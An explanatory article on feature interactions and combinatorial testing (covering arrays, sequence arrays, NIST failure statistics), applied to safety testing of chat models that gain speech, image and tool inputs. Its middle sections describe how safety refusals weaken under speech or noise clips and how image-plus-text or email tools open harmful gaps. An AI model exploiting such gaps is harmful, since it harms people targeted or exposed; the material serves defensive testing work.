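# Feature interactions and safety testing when AI models gain new inputs and tools

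## What is a feature interaction, and how can a new input create one?

A feature interaction is behaviour that appears when a system runs several features together but does not follow from how each behaves alone. The standard example involves two telephone features, call waiting and call forwarding on busy. Call waiting lets someone who is already talking take a second call. As Griffeth explained in *Making a Simple Interface Complex* (1996), the new caller hears ringing instead of a busy tone, the subscriber hears a short tone over the conversation, and a quick press on the switch-hook puts the first caller on hold and connects the second. Call forwarding on busy instead sends the second call to another number.

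Call waiting and call forwarding each work on a line that has only one of them. On a line with both, a second call triggers two incompatible actions, forwarding the call and playing the call-waiting tone. Whichever the exchange does, the subscriber loses the other feature and is let down, as Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2003) note in *Feature interaction*, a review of the field. If the designers never settled which action should take priority, the system can reach an undefined and possibly unsafe state, according to *Feature Interactions* (2014), the report of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer-science centre.

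### Features, and what counts as an interaction

A feature is a separately added unit of functionality. Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, written at AT&T, describes a system as a base plus a series of increments: B + F1 + F2 + F3 and so on. Features are popular with developers because they are easy to add and change. The price, on Calder and colleagues' account, is that different people usually build the features at different times and test them in isolation. (Machine-learning researchers also use the word "feature", but for a variable inside a model's data, such as a word in a film review. That meaning plays no part here.)

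Some conflicts are much harder to spot than the one on the busy line. Suppose Alice has a screening feature that blocks calls from her phone to Carol. She calls Bob, whose phone is set to forward calls to Carol when he is busy. The phone system must either connect Alice to Carol, which defeats the screening, or block the call, which defeats the forwarding. The two features belong to different people and act at different stages of the call, so nobody checking only one person's settings would see a problem.

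Such conflicts are not rare. Griffeth examined eight common telephone features, which form 28 pairs, and found that 20 pairs had interactions the telephone industry had already had to specify. Some pairs had more than one, for a total of 37 interactions.

Many feature interactions are intended, which Zave thinks most of the literature misses. For example, engineers design advanced cruise control in a car to build on the basic version. Deciding whether an interaction is a fault therefore requires a specification, a statement of what the system should do. In *Exploring Feature Interactions in the Wild* (2013), Apel, Kolesnikov and colleagues say that a set of features interacts if the combined system violates the specification and the violation goes away when any one of the features is absent. With n features, there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 sets of two or more that could interact in this way, including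 n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Griffeth's eight features form 247 such sets, of which 28 are pairs. Apel and colleagues expect far fewer actual interactions than the formula allows, since otherwise nobody could build working systems out of features. However, developers do not know in advance which sets will violate the specification.

The specification also has to cover the whole system. *Feature interaction* (Nhlabatsi, Laney and Nuseibeh, 2008), a survey of the security side of the problem, recounts a case from email. One feature sends an automatic reply when a person is on holiday. Another forwards any message sent to a group address to every member of the group. When a message to the group reaches the absent member, the automatic reply goes back to the group address, which forwards it to everyone, including the absent member. This triggers another reply, and the cycle never stops. Both features meet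 their own requirements, so a tester who checked only those requirements would pass them both.

### From telephone exchanges to software in general

Telephone engineers named the feature interaction problem. Computer-controlled exchanges had made features possible in the 1960s, and by the late 1980s there were so many that their interactions had become a crisis for the industry. In 1989 Bowen and five colleagues published a conference paper titled *The Feature Interaction Problem in Telecommunications Systems*. *Service Interaction Strategies for the Intelligent Network*, a Bell Labs abstract from the same year, describes engineers working out how each new feature should behave alongside every existing one.

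Other engineers later recognised the same problem in their own systems. In 2005, Bruns's *Foundations for Features* called it a general problem of software engineering that had proved hard to define precisely. The Dagstuhl seminar's list of affected fields includes web services, cars and computational biology. Nhlabatsi and colleagues give an example from cars. An alarm system keeps the doors locked, and a crash-protection system unlocks them after an impact on the front bumper so that rescuers can reach the passengers. A thief can therefore get past the alarm system by hitting the bumper with a hammer, even though the crash system is working as its designers intended.

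Zave lists common causes of interactions, and one is directly relevant to AI models: features rely on assumptions about technology, and technology changes. For example, programmers made call waiting interrupt every channel of the person on hold, which made sense when every call was voice only. But when someone on a video call switches to a voice-only caller, only the sound of the video call needs to pause, and the old feature cuts the picture as well. Call waiting hadn't changed, but a new kind of input had made one of its assumptions false.

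### How chat models gain inputs and tools

Developers first train a chat model to predict text across a huge collection of documents, which gives it knowledge and fluency but no reliable habit of declining harmful requests. They then train it on example conversations in which the model refuses such requests or gives a safe partial answer. They also use reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's responses and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the company's reasoning models work through a chain of thought before answering, which helps them follow the company's written policies. This training produces a learned tendency to refuse rather than a fixed rule in code, and only testing can show how far that tendency extends beyond the examples.

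A modality is a kind of input or output, such as text, image, speech or video. A tool is an outside function that the model can call, such as web search or email. GPT-6 Astra takes in text and images and produces text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page for developers lists ten tools for it, including web search, a code interpreter and control of a computer. By the formula above, ten tools allow 1,013 sets of two or more. The modalities in a model's training data can differ from the ones it accepts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* lists video and audio as well as text and images, but the audiovisual material was used in the form of captions, transcripts and similar text.

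Each modality and each tool is a feature in the telephone engineers' sense, and a developer can add one to a model after its safety training is complete. This may create a safety gap, which is a set of conditions under which the model does harm that it avoids under the conditions its developers used to train or test it. A new input can create such a gap in three ways.

### Three ways to open a safety gap

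A model's existing safety training may not work on a new input. A model can learn to refuse a typed request and still comply when someone speaks it. *RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight speech-capable models on unsafe or stereotyping requests in five languages, using recordings of volunteers' voices. It presented the same content in different forms. In one, a volunteer spoke the harmful part and a short typed question followed. In another, the whole request was typed and came with a clip of silence or background noise. Another version was text only.

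Harmful or borderline responses were most common overall with speech. Among the models with openly available weights, the rate broadly rose from text alone, to text with a meaningless clip, to speech. Adding the meaningless clip weakened refusal in most of these models, which is surprising because the written words were identical and the clip contained no information.

The newer modality is not always the weaker one. Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, compared how toxic two models' responses were when the same prompt came as audio and as text. Phi4 tended to be more toxic in response to audio and Qwen2 in response to text, though neither difference was large. A developer therefore has to test each model to find out which modality is weaker. This is simple in principle, because testing speech alone will reveal a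 gap that occurs in speech alone.

Two inputs may also be harmless separately but harmful together, and testing each one alone won't reveal the problem. Apel and colleagues describe a software example in which one email feature encrypts messages and another forwards them automatically. A sends an encrypted message to B, whose computer forwards it to C. If B's computer lacks the key for encrypting to C, it forwards the message as plain text, exposing its contents. In a chat model, the two inputs can be a picture and a sentence. A photograph of a stranger is innocuous, and the typed question "Where does this person live?" means nothing without a picture. Together, they form a request to help track someone down. A filter that checked the image and text separately could correctly approve both. OpenAI's tests of image input for GPT-6 Astra therefore use disallowed requests that combine text and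 images.

Finally, a new tool may turn a harmless answer into a harmful act. Suppose a user asks a model to draft a reply to a customer, and the draft quotes a confidential file. If the model can only write the draft, the user can catch the mistake before sending it. If the model also has an email tool and permission to send, the same draft can leak confidential information. Zave describes a similar problem with ordinary email. Bob writes to Alice through a service that hides his address, and he also has an automatic holiday reply. When Alice writes to him, the automatic reply goes directly to her from his real address and reveals who he is. The harm comes from sending the reply, even if its text is polite and correct.

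Testing only what the model writes can miss this kind of harm. OpenAI says that for tasks in which GPT-6 Astra can act, such as chats with connected plugins, it designed its evaluations to test the safety of the model's actions and "not just the final response".

### Main effects and interactions

When testers find a higher failure rate under a combination of conditions, they still need to work out whether the combination itself is the cause or whether each condition just adds a little risk of its own. Statisticians use the term "main effect" for what one condition contributes on its own, and "interaction" for whatever the separate contributions cannot account for.

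In an invented example, testers send a model the same harmful requests in typed English, typed Spanish and spoken English. A judge, which can be a person, program or model, decides whether each response is safe. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that draw a harmful response, is 2% for typed English, 4% for typed Spanish and 4% for spoken English. What rate should the testers expect for spoken Spanish?

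The simplest prediction adds the effects. Switching to Spanish adds 2 percentage points and switching to speech adds another 2, so the predicted rate for spoken Spanish is 6%. The other common method multiplies odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The odds of a harmful answer are 2/98, or about 0.020, in typed English and 4/96, or about 0.042, in both typed Spanish and spoken English. Spanish and speech therefore each multiply the odds by about 2.04. Applying both multipliers to the odds for typed English gives about 0.085, which is a rate of about 8%.

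Now suppose the testers observe 15%. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives formulas for the size of an interaction on each scale. On the additive scale, the observed rate is 9 percentage points (15 − 4 − 4 + 2) higher than the separate effects predict. On the odds scale, the observed odds are about 2.1 times the predicted odds. On both scales, speech and Spanish make each other's effects worse.

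A result of 8% would have been less clear. It is 2 points above the additive prediction but almost exactly matches the prediction from multiplying the odds, so one analyst could correctly report an interaction and another could correctly deny it from the same data. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* gives a similar example, in which a treatment raises an outcome from 5 to 10 in one group and from 15 to 20 in another. The difference is 5 in both groups, but the treatment doubles the outcome in the first and raises it by a third in the second. A claim that two conditions interact is therefore incomplete without the scale used to measure the interaction.

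The strength of the evidence also depends on the amount of data. With 100 independent requests in each of the four conditions, the 9-point interaction would have a standard error of about 4.7 points and would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. With 1,000 requests in each, the standard error would be about 1.5 points, and the result would be hard to dismiss as chance.

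Published averages often cover only main effects. Savoldi and colleagues report that unsafe responses rose from 5.1% in English to 10.0% in the other four languages, averaged over their eight models. That is a large effect of language, but it doesn't show whether speaking Spanish is riskier than the separate effects of speech and of Spanish would suggest. Finding out requires comparing spoken Spanish with written Spanish, spoken English and written English.

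A factor is a condition that the experimenter varies, such as language, and a value is one of its settings, such as Spanish. A configuration is one choice of value for every factor, and a factorial design is an experiment that includes every configuration. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) reports that farm researchers at Rothamsted in England were using factorial designs in the 1840s, and that in 1926 the statistician Ronald Fisher stressed that they were the only way to learn about interactions.

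Two factors with two values each make four configurations, but five languages, three forms of input and ten tools that can each be on or off make 5 × 3 × 2¹⁰, or 15,360. Testing each configuration with 1,000 requests would produce more than 15 million responses to judge. To avoid testing every configuration, software testers use covering arrays, which are much shorter lists of tests in which every pair of values, or every triple, still appears at least once.

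## How do covering arrays test many combinations with few tests?

A covering array can be short because a system has far fewer pairs of values than configurations, and each test covers many pairs. The model with five languages, three forms of input and ten tools that can be on or off has 15,360 configurations but only 355 pairs, such as Spanish with speech, or web search on with email off. Each test sets all twelve factors, so it covers 66 of those pairs.

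A t-way combination is a choice of values for t of the factors, such as a pair (t = 2) or a triple (t = 3). A covering array of strength t is a set of tests that includes every t-way combination at least once. Each test is one configuration, and testers of a chat model would run their whole set of harmful requests in that configuration.

### Counting configurations and combinations

A system with k factors of v values each has vᵏ configurations, because each factor multiplies the total by v. A t-way combination is a choice of t of the k factors and a value for each. There are C(k, t) ways to choose the factors (for example, C(4, 2) = 6) and vᵗ ways to choose their values, so there are C(k, t) × vᵗ t-way combinations.

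The number of configurations grows much faster than the number of pairs of settings as controls are added. *Combinatorial Software Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2009) describes a factory control system with 20 controls, each with ten settings. It has 10²⁰ configurations, which would take about three million years to test at a million tests a second. But it has only 19,000 pairs of settings from different controls, and 180 well-chosen tests cover them all.

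Any t factors with v values each have vᵗ combinations of values, and each test covers only one of these, so a covering array needs at least vᵗ tests. If the factors have different numbers of values, the lower bound is the product of the t largest numbers.

For the model with 15,360 configurations, covering every pair of settings takes at least 5 × 3 = 15 tests, one for each language in each form of input, and 15 are enough. In one such design, each tool is on in just one of the three tests for each language. All ten tools are on for typed English, each tool is on at least once in every form of input, and no two tools are on in exactly the same tests. Any two tools are then both on for typed English and both off for spoken English, and each is on in some test where the other is off. This reduces the number of responses to judge from 15 million to 15,000.

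### Nine tests for 81 configurations

A smaller example fits in one table. It has four factors with three values each:

- language: English, Spanish or Swahili
- channel: typed, text in an image, or speech
- tool: none, web search or email
- history: first turn, tenth turn, or after a long document

These make 3⁴ = 81 configurations and 6 × 9 = 54 pairs. Each test covers six pairs, so the floor is nine tests.

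Many testers would start from a default, such as a typed English request on the first turn with no tool, and change one factor at a time. *The AETG System* (Cohen, Dalal and colleagues, 1997) works through this approach for a telephone exchange with four factors of three values each. It also takes nine tests, but they cover only 30 of the 54 pairs of values. They miss the 24 pairs in which both factors differ from the default. For the chat model, these would include a spoken request in Spanish, because the tester would try each new condition only on its own.

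The following nine tests cover all 54 pairs. Each code has one digit for each of the four factors, and the digits 0, 1 and 2 stand for that factor's values in the order listed above.

| Code | Language | Channel | Tool | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | English | typed | none | first turn |
| 0111 | English | text in an image | web search | tenth turn |
| 0222 | English | speech | email | after a long document |
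| 1012 | Spanish | typed | web search | after a long document |
| 1120 | Spanish | text in an image | email | first turn |
| 1201 | Spanish | speech | none | tenth turn |
| 2021 | Swahili | typed | email | tenth turn |
| 2102 | Swahili | text in an image | none | after a long document |
| 2210 | Swahili | speech | web search | first turn |

The nine tests in the table use each combination of language and channel once. The tool digit is the remainder after dividing the sum of the language and channel digits by 3. The history digit is calculated the same way, but with the language digit doubled first. For spoken Swahili, 2 + 2 = 4 leaves 1 (web search), and 4 + 2 = 6 leaves 0 (first turn). Any two digits of a code determine the other two, so no pair can appear in two tests. The nine tests contain six pairs each, so together they cover all 54.

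The nine tests cover only 36 of the 108 triples. Spanish and speech appear together in just one test, 1201, which has no tool, so no test combines spoken Spanish with the email tool. A model that leaked data only under those three conditions together would pass all nine tests. The smallest set that covers every triple has 27 tests, one for each combination of language, channel and tool, with the history digit set to the remainder when the sum of the other three digits is divided by 3. Whether the extra 18 tests are worth running depends on how often real failures need three conditions.

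Testers also have to work out which combination made a test fail. Suppose the model fails whenever someone speaks Swahili to it. Test 2210 fails, but it contains five other pairs, and none of them appears in any of the eight tests that passed, so any of the six could be the cause. The testers need further runs to find out which, for example with one factor changed at a time. The 27-test array avoids these extra runs because three of its tests contain spoken Swahili, all three fail, and they have no other pair in common. *Combinatorial Design Theory and Applications for Software Testing* (Kampel, 2024) gives the general result that an array of strength t + 1 can identify a single t-way combination that always causes failure.

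### From balanced designs to covering arrays

In the nine-test table, every pair appears exactly once. Statisticians call a design an orthogonal array when every combination appears equally often, a balance that helps them estimate effects. Software testers borrowed such designs in the 1980s. Kampel traces the first ones to Latin squares, which are grids in which every symbol appears once in each row and column. With v values per factor, a design built from Latin squares covers all pairs in v² tests, but it can include at most v + 1 factors. The nine-test table has three values per factor, so its four factors are the maximum.

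A tester looking for failures doesn't need a balanced design, in which every pair of settings appears equally often. Each pair only has to appear at least once, and the mathematician Colbourn defines covering arrays by relaxing the older requirement of balance in this way. Cohen and colleagues report that for 100 on-off factors, a balanced design needs 101 tests and an unbalanced one needs only ten.

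Ten tests are enough to cover all four on/off combinations of every pair among a hundred factors. In the first test, every factor is off. Each factor is then on in exactly five of the other nine tests, and no two factors have the same set of five. There are 126 ways to choose five tests out of nine, so each of the hundred factors can have a different set. Any two factors are both off in the first test. Two sets of five out of nine always overlap, so both factors are on in at least one test. Because the two sets are different but the same size, each factor is also on in at least one test where the other is off.

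### Why the number of tests grows so slowly

The number of tests also grows with the logarithm of the number of factors when factors have other numbers of values. Cohen and colleagues prove this for pairs with an averaging argument. If each factor has v values, a random test has a 1/v² chance of containing any particular pair, so on average it covers 1/v² of the pairs still uncovered. The best available test must cover at least that fraction.

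A tester who always picks the test that covers the most uncovered pairs therefore covers at least 1/v² of the remaining pairs each time. Starting from U pairs, at most U(1 − 1/v²)ʳ remain after r tests. This bound drops below one after about v² × ln U tests, at which point every pair is covered. For general t, Kampel bounds the number of tests by vᵗ × ln(vᵗ × C(k, t)) + 1.

The number of factors, k, appears only inside the logarithm. For pairs of three-valued factors, doubling k raises the bound by about 13 tests, whether k goes from 10 to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. The number of tests needed can also be well below the bound. For 13 three-valued factors, which have 1,594,323 possible configurations, the bound is almost 60 tests, but Cohen and colleagues print an array that covers every pair of values in 15. For 40 such factors, they need 21 tests.

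Strength is much more expensive, because t is an exponent. Lei, Kacker and colleagues, in *IPOG*, generated arrays for ten factors with five values each, a system with 9,765,625 configurations:

| Strength t | Floor (5ᵗ) | Tests in the array |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 48 |
| 3 | 125 | 308 |
| 4 | 625 | 1,843 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 10,119 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 50,920 |

The number of values per factor matters almost as much. With ten factors at strength 4, Lei and colleagues needed 46 tests when each factor had two values and 28,985 when each had ten. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, therefore advise testers to limit each factor to eight or ten values. Testers have to reduce a continuous or nearly continuous quantity to a few representative values. In the table above, "tenth turn" represents every conversation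 of moderate length, so the array would miss a failure at turn 40.

### Building an array one factor at a time

According to Kampel, no known efficient method finds the shortest covering array in every case. Rules like the one with remainders work only for certain numbers of factors and values. Practical tools mostly use greedy methods, which make the best choice available at each step but may produce a list somewhat longer than necessary.

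IPOG, the method of Lei and colleagues, starts with every combination of values for the first t factors, then adds the other factors one at a time, each in two steps. In horizontal growth, it extends every existing test with the value of the new factor that covers the most new combinations. In vertical growth, it adds tests for any combinations still missing.

Here is how that goes for pairs in the chat-model example.

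1. Write out the nine combinations of language and channel, from typed English to spoken Swahili.
2. Add the tool factor, which brings 18 new pairs: nine with language and nine with channel. The three English tests get no tool, web search and email in turn, and each choice covers two new pairs.
3. Typed Spanish comes next. "No tool" would cover only one new pair, because typed input has already appeared without a tool. Web search and email would each cover two, so take web search.
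4. Spanish text in an image produces another tie, this time between email and no tool. Take email. Each of the remaining four tests then has one value that covers two new pairs, and the nine tests cover all 18.
5. Add the history factor in the same way. It brings 27 new pairs, and every test can cover three of them. The result is the nine-test table above.

How the program breaks the tie in step 4 can affect the number of tests. If it picks "no tool" there, spoken Spanish can gain only one new pair, whatever its tool. The finished list may then lack two pairs, Spanish with email and text in an image with email. Vertical growth would cover both by adding a tenth test, Spanish text in an image with the email tool. Because the choices were tied at step 4, the program had no basis for choosing the better one.

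In larger systems, a test added to cover a missing combination often needs specific values for only some of its factors. IPOG leaves the other factors unset and fills them in later if doing so can cover another missing combination.

The AETG system, which Cohen and colleagues built at the telephone research company Bellcore, instead completes each test before starting the next. For each test, it generates 50 candidates and keeps the one that covers the most new pairs. It starts each candidate with the value that occurs in the most uncovered pairs, then takes the remaining factors in random order and gives each the value that adds the most new pairs. Because the order is random, repeated runs produce lists of different lengths. Keeping the shortest of 50 lists sometimes cut the number of tests by another 10 to 20 percent.

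Building a covering array takes effort, but it requires fewer tests than picking them at random. Random tests cover most combinations quickly but take a long time to reach the last few. For ten factors with four values each, Kuhn and colleagues report that a covering array covers every triple of values in 151 tests, while random selection needs more than 900.

### Combinations that cannot occur

Real products rule out some combinations. If the chat model's voice mode has no email tool, test 0222 in the table can't be run, because it combines spoken English with email after a long document. Deleting the test would be a mistake. Every pair appears only once in the table, so five possible pairs would go untested, including English with email, and speech after a long document.

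Two tests can replace it: spoken English with no tool and typed English with email, both after a long document. Together they restore the five lost pairs and bring the total to ten tests. Cohen and colleagues also get ten tests for their telephone example, in which the forbidden pair is an international call to a freephone number.

A constraint can also shorten the list of tests. Kuhn and colleagues describe an application that has to run on 72 combinations of operating system, browser, network protocol, processor and database. Ten tests cover every pair of values. One of the browsers runs on only one of the operating systems, and when they gave the generator that rule, the list dropped to nine.

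Constraints can imply other constraints that nobody wrote down. Suppose a product offers Swahili only by voice, and its voice mode has no email tool. Together, these rules make it impossible to combine Swahili with email, even though neither rule excludes that pair by itself. A generator that doesn't detect this will keep trying to cover a pair that no valid test can contain.

*Avocado* (Richter, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that works out such consequences in advance. It first turns each constraint into a forbidden combination. It then looks for a factor whose every value occurs in some forbidden combination, removes that factor from those combinations, and merges what remains into a new forbidden combination. In the Swahili example, the factor is channel. Typed and image input each rule out Swahili, and speech rules out email, so the new forbidden combination is Swahili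 with email. The tool also discards any forbidden combination that contains a smaller one. It repeats both steps until nothing changes, then starts generating tests.

### Higher strength for chosen factors

Testers often have reason to worry about a few factors more than the rest. A mixed-strength array, which Kampel calls a variable-strength array, covers triples or larger combinations of those factors and only pairs elsewhere. Raising the strength of the whole array instead would increase the number of tests from 48 to 308 for ten five-valued factors.

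If three of those ten factors are language, channel and tool, covering every triple of their values takes at least 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 tests. The other seven factors need not add any, because 125 tests can cover every triple for these three factors and every pair among all ten.

AETG had an early version of this, in which the tester puts the important factors in a group and sets a higher strength for it. The program builds the array for that group first, treats each row as a partly completed test, and fills in the other factors so that all remaining pairs appear. The result depends heavily on choosing the right group. If the dangerous triple is language, tool and history, an array that covers triples of language, channel and tool may never include it.

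### Covering the order of events

The history factor in the table records how long a conversation has gone on, but not the order of events, which can determine whether harm is possible. For example, a model can leak a confidential file in an email only if it opens the file before sending that email.

Ordinary covering arrays ignore the order of events within a test, so Kuhn and colleagues developed sequence covering arrays to test different orders. Each test contains every event once, and for any t events, each possible order appears in at least one test, possibly with other events in between. For t = 2, two tests are enough for any number of events. The first test runs the events in any order and the second runs them in reverse, so every pair occurs in both orders.

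For t = 3 the floor is six tests, because three events have six possible orders and one test can show only one of them. Take four events in a conversation: the model opens a document (D), searches the web (W), switches to speech (S) and sends an email (E). They have 24 possible orders, and an array that Kuhn and colleagues give for four events covers every order of every three in just six tests:

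- D, E, W, S
- W, D, S, E
- W, E, S, D
- S, D, W, E
- S, E, W, D
- E, D, S, W

In the fourth test, for example, a document, a web search and an email occur in that order. Ten events have 3,628,800 possible orders, but 14 tests cover every order of any three events, and 72 cover every order of any four. Because each event happens only once per test, the method cannot find a failure that requires two emails.

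Some orders are impossible, just as some combinations are. Kuhn and colleagues describe tests of a system in which an operator boots a laptop, opens an application, runs a scan and connects five devices. These eight steps can be arranged in 40,320 orders, but the laptop must boot before the application opens, and the application must open before the scan runs. Around 7,000 orders were both possible and worth distinguishing. The testers started from a ready-made array, fixed the sequences that broke these rules, and ended with 19 tests.

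The order in which tests are run can also matter if the system carries state from one test to the next. In *Ordered t-way Combinations for Testing State-based Systems*, Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker give an example of a file program tested with a covering array of six tests. One error appears only when the program tries to write at the end of a file that is already full. The six tests miss the error in their listed order but expose it when two of them are swapped.

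The paper proves that running s covering arrays one after another covers every sequence of s combinations, though other tests may come between the combinations. For a chat model that keeps memories from earlier conversations, testers could run the nine-test table twice without clearing the memory. Each of the 54 pairs in the first run would then come before each of the 54 pairs in the second, so 18 tests would cover all 54 × 54 = 2,916 sequences of two pairs, including those that repeat a pair.

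## How many conditions does it take to trigger a software failure?

A covering array of strength t is guaranteed to trigger a failure only if that failure needs t or fewer conditions. If most failures needed seven or eight conditions, testing every pair would achieve little, and an array strong enough to help would usually be too large to run. The usefulness of covering arrays therefore depends on how many conditions real failures need, which can be learned only from failure records.

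In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) use a microwave oven to show how to count the conditions that trigger a failure. If the oven's controller fails when the power is set to "High" and the timer to 20 minutes, the failure needs two conditions. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began counting conditions in 1999. The only earlier study that Kuhn and colleagues cite covered one screen of a database program with two known faults.

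### Counting conditions in failure reports

Wallace and Kuhn took the first large set of records, 15 years of medical device recalls, from the US Food and Drug Administration. Software-controlled devices accounted for 342 recalls, but only 109 of the records had enough detail to show how many conditions the failure needed. According to Kuhn and colleagues, testing all pairs of settings would have exposed 97% of those 109 flaws. Only three needed more than two conditions, and the most any flaw needed was four.

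In *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing*, Kuhn and Reilly (2002) examined bug reports from two open-source projects: 194 from the Mozilla web browser, all marked as critical, verified and fixed, and 171 from the Apache web server. They worked out from each description how many conditions triggered the bug. For example, one report said that a "subscribe" window stayed blank until the user entered a search term, and they counted opening the window as the one condition. One or two conditions were enough to trigger 76% of the browser bugs and 70% of the server bugs, and no bug needed more than six.

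The 2004 paper added 329 error reports from a large NASA system, still in development, for storing and analysing scientific data. In their 2010 guide, Kuhn and colleagues listed these results alongside two more sets, one from network security software and one from a module of an aircraft collision-avoidance system in which researchers had planted the errors. The table gives the percentage of failures that needed no more than the stated number of conditions.

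| Software | Reports | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 109 | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mozilla browser | 194 | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Apache server | 171 | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA data system | 329 | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | not stated | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Collision avoidance (planted errors) | not stated | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

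Most failures need only one or two conditions, and progressively fewer need three or more, a pattern Kuhn and colleagues call the interaction rule. No failure in these studies needed more than six. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, the total later reached thousands of failure reports, and still none involved more than six conditions.

The rule describes the shape of the curve, but the curves differ a good deal. Testing every pair would be sure to expose 97% of the medical device failures but only 62% of the network security failures. Results also varied within a single program. Kuhn and colleagues report that in the planning software on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, pairs of inputs exposed over 80% of the bugs in two components but only about half of the bugs in the engine and interface components.

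The percentages in the table are minimums, because an array built to cover pairs also covers some triples by chance. The nine-test array for the chat model contains a third of the possible triples. If every triple were equally likely to cause a failure, the array would catch about a third of the failures that need three conditions. With the browser's figures, including those failures would raise the share caught from 76% to about 82%.

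### Why few failures need many conditions

One explanation is that little of a program's code runs only after many checks, so few failures should need many conditions. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a program that checks whether pressure is below 10 and, if so, whether volume is above 300. The faulty code comes after the second check, so it runs only when both conditions are true.

They compared this idea with 7,685 branching statements from five airborne systems. One variable was enough to decide 74% of the statements, two or fewer decided 94%, and three or fewer decided 98%. The NASA data system's failures have nearly the same distribution. The browser, server and network security failures needed more conditions than the branches suggest. Nesting may explain some of this difference, because counting the variables in each statement separately would record the pressure and volume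 example as two branches with one variable each.

Testing itself may account for more of it. In *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing*, Kacker and Kuhn (2016) built a model from assumptions about how many conditions branches contain and what share of t-way combinations testing has already tried. They report that the model closely reproduces the observed distributions.

A made-up example shows how the two assumptions work together. Suppose a new program has 1,000 faults, in the same proportions as the avionics branches: 741 need one condition, 196 need two, 45 need three, 12 need four, and a handful need more. Testers have tried 90% of single values, 70% of pairs, 40% of triples and 20% of four-way combinations, and developers have fixed every fault the tests found. About 74, 59, 27 and 10 faults remain in the first four groups. Single-condition faults have fallen from 74%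 of the total to about 44%, close to the Apache server's 42%. The program now has far fewer faults, but a larger share of them need several conditions.

If this account is right, failures in released products should need more conditions than failures in products still in development, but the evidence is mixed. The network security failures came from released products and do need more conditions than most of the others. But the medical devices had also been released, and testing pairs of conditions would have exposed a larger share of their failures than of the failures in the browser, the server or the NASA system, which were all still in development. Kuhn and colleagues had expected the opposite, and concluded that it is not safe to assume that failures in released products always come from rare combinations.

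The branch counts also show that six is not a natural limit. Nineteen of the 7,685 statements involved seven or more variables, and one of them involved 19 variables. A mistake in code that runs only when one of those statements is satisfied could take more than six conditions to trigger, although if the statement joins its variables with "or", one true variable may be enough.

### What the reports leave out

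Failure reports include only the failures somebody noticed, and failures that need many conditions happen less often and are harder to notice. Kuhn and Reilly acknowledge that the reports don't show how thoroughly anyone had tested the software, so people may have been finding the easier bugs.

The missing detail in the medical recalls matters for the same reason. Nobody knows how many conditions the other 233 failures needed. Testing every pair of conditions would have exposed only 31% of the 342 failures if all 233 needed three or more conditions, and 99% if none did. The true figure is probably much closer to 99%, but the unclassified recalls may well differ from the classified ones, because engineers struggle to fully describe a failure they cannot reproduce.

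Software engineers call a bug a Bohrbug if it depends only on direct factors, such as the program's input, and is usually easy to reproduce. A Mandelbug also depends on at least one indirect factor, such as timing or the state of the surrounding system, and is generally much harder to reproduce. *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors* (Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff, 2016) suggests that Mandelbugs need more conditions than Bohrbugs. According to the paper, combinatorial tests can still find Mandelbugs as long as the indirect factors are present when the tests run. However, a tester who doesn't know that timing matters is unlikely to include it.

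The counts can also be too high. Server reports often listed a whole set of configuration settings when perhaps only one or two were needed. Kuhn and Reilly could not always tell, so some bugs recorded as needing six conditions may have needed fewer. This affects the most quoted number in the field. The 0.6% of browser bugs that needed six conditions represents a single report, and the server's 3.6% represents six reports at most.

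The absence of reported failures involving more than six conditions is also only limited evidence that such failures don't occur. The medical, browser, server and NASA sets contain 803 reports in total, none of which describes a seven-condition failure. Even if these reports were a random sample of all failures, seven-condition failures could still make up almost 0.4% of the total, at the usual 95% confidence level. NIST's later reports tighten that limit, but they cannot correct for unreported failures. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* says that testing all four-way to six-way combinations gives very strong assurance but "no guarantee of finding all defects".

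Kuhn and colleagues also say that testing every combination up to the right size amounts to exhaustive testing only if the software does not depend on complex sequences of events and its variables have a small set of discrete values. They mention the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft, where a complex series of events deadlocked critical processes. Sequence covering arrays deal with the order of events, but the percentages in the table come from studies that counted only the number of conditions. A long conversation with a chat model is a sequence of events, and its inputs are not limited to a small set of discrete values.

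### The case against pairwise testing

By the time these studies appeared, many testers already treated pairwise testing, which covers all pairs, as a standard method. Bach and Schroeder (2006) object to that status in *Pairwise Testing: A Best Practice That Isn't*. Bach describes combinatorial testing as one of his favourite things, so they are criticising the hype rather than the technique.

A tester writing at DevelopSense, a software-testing site, recalls doing careful planning of this kind on a product that badly needed testing at once. He thinks he should have been operating and observing the product instead. It was due for release within weeks, but it came out four months late, was withdrawn, and was released again about six months after that.

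NIST's researchers accept part of the criticism. Their 2010 guide warns that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more, and their answer is to test larger combinations. For the network security software, going from pairs to triples would raise the share of failures certain to be exposed from 62% to 87%, and four-way combinations would raise it to 98%. But Kuhn and colleagues estimate that covering every four-way combination in a system the size of the factory example, with 20 controls, could take 20,000 tests, compared with 180 for pairs.

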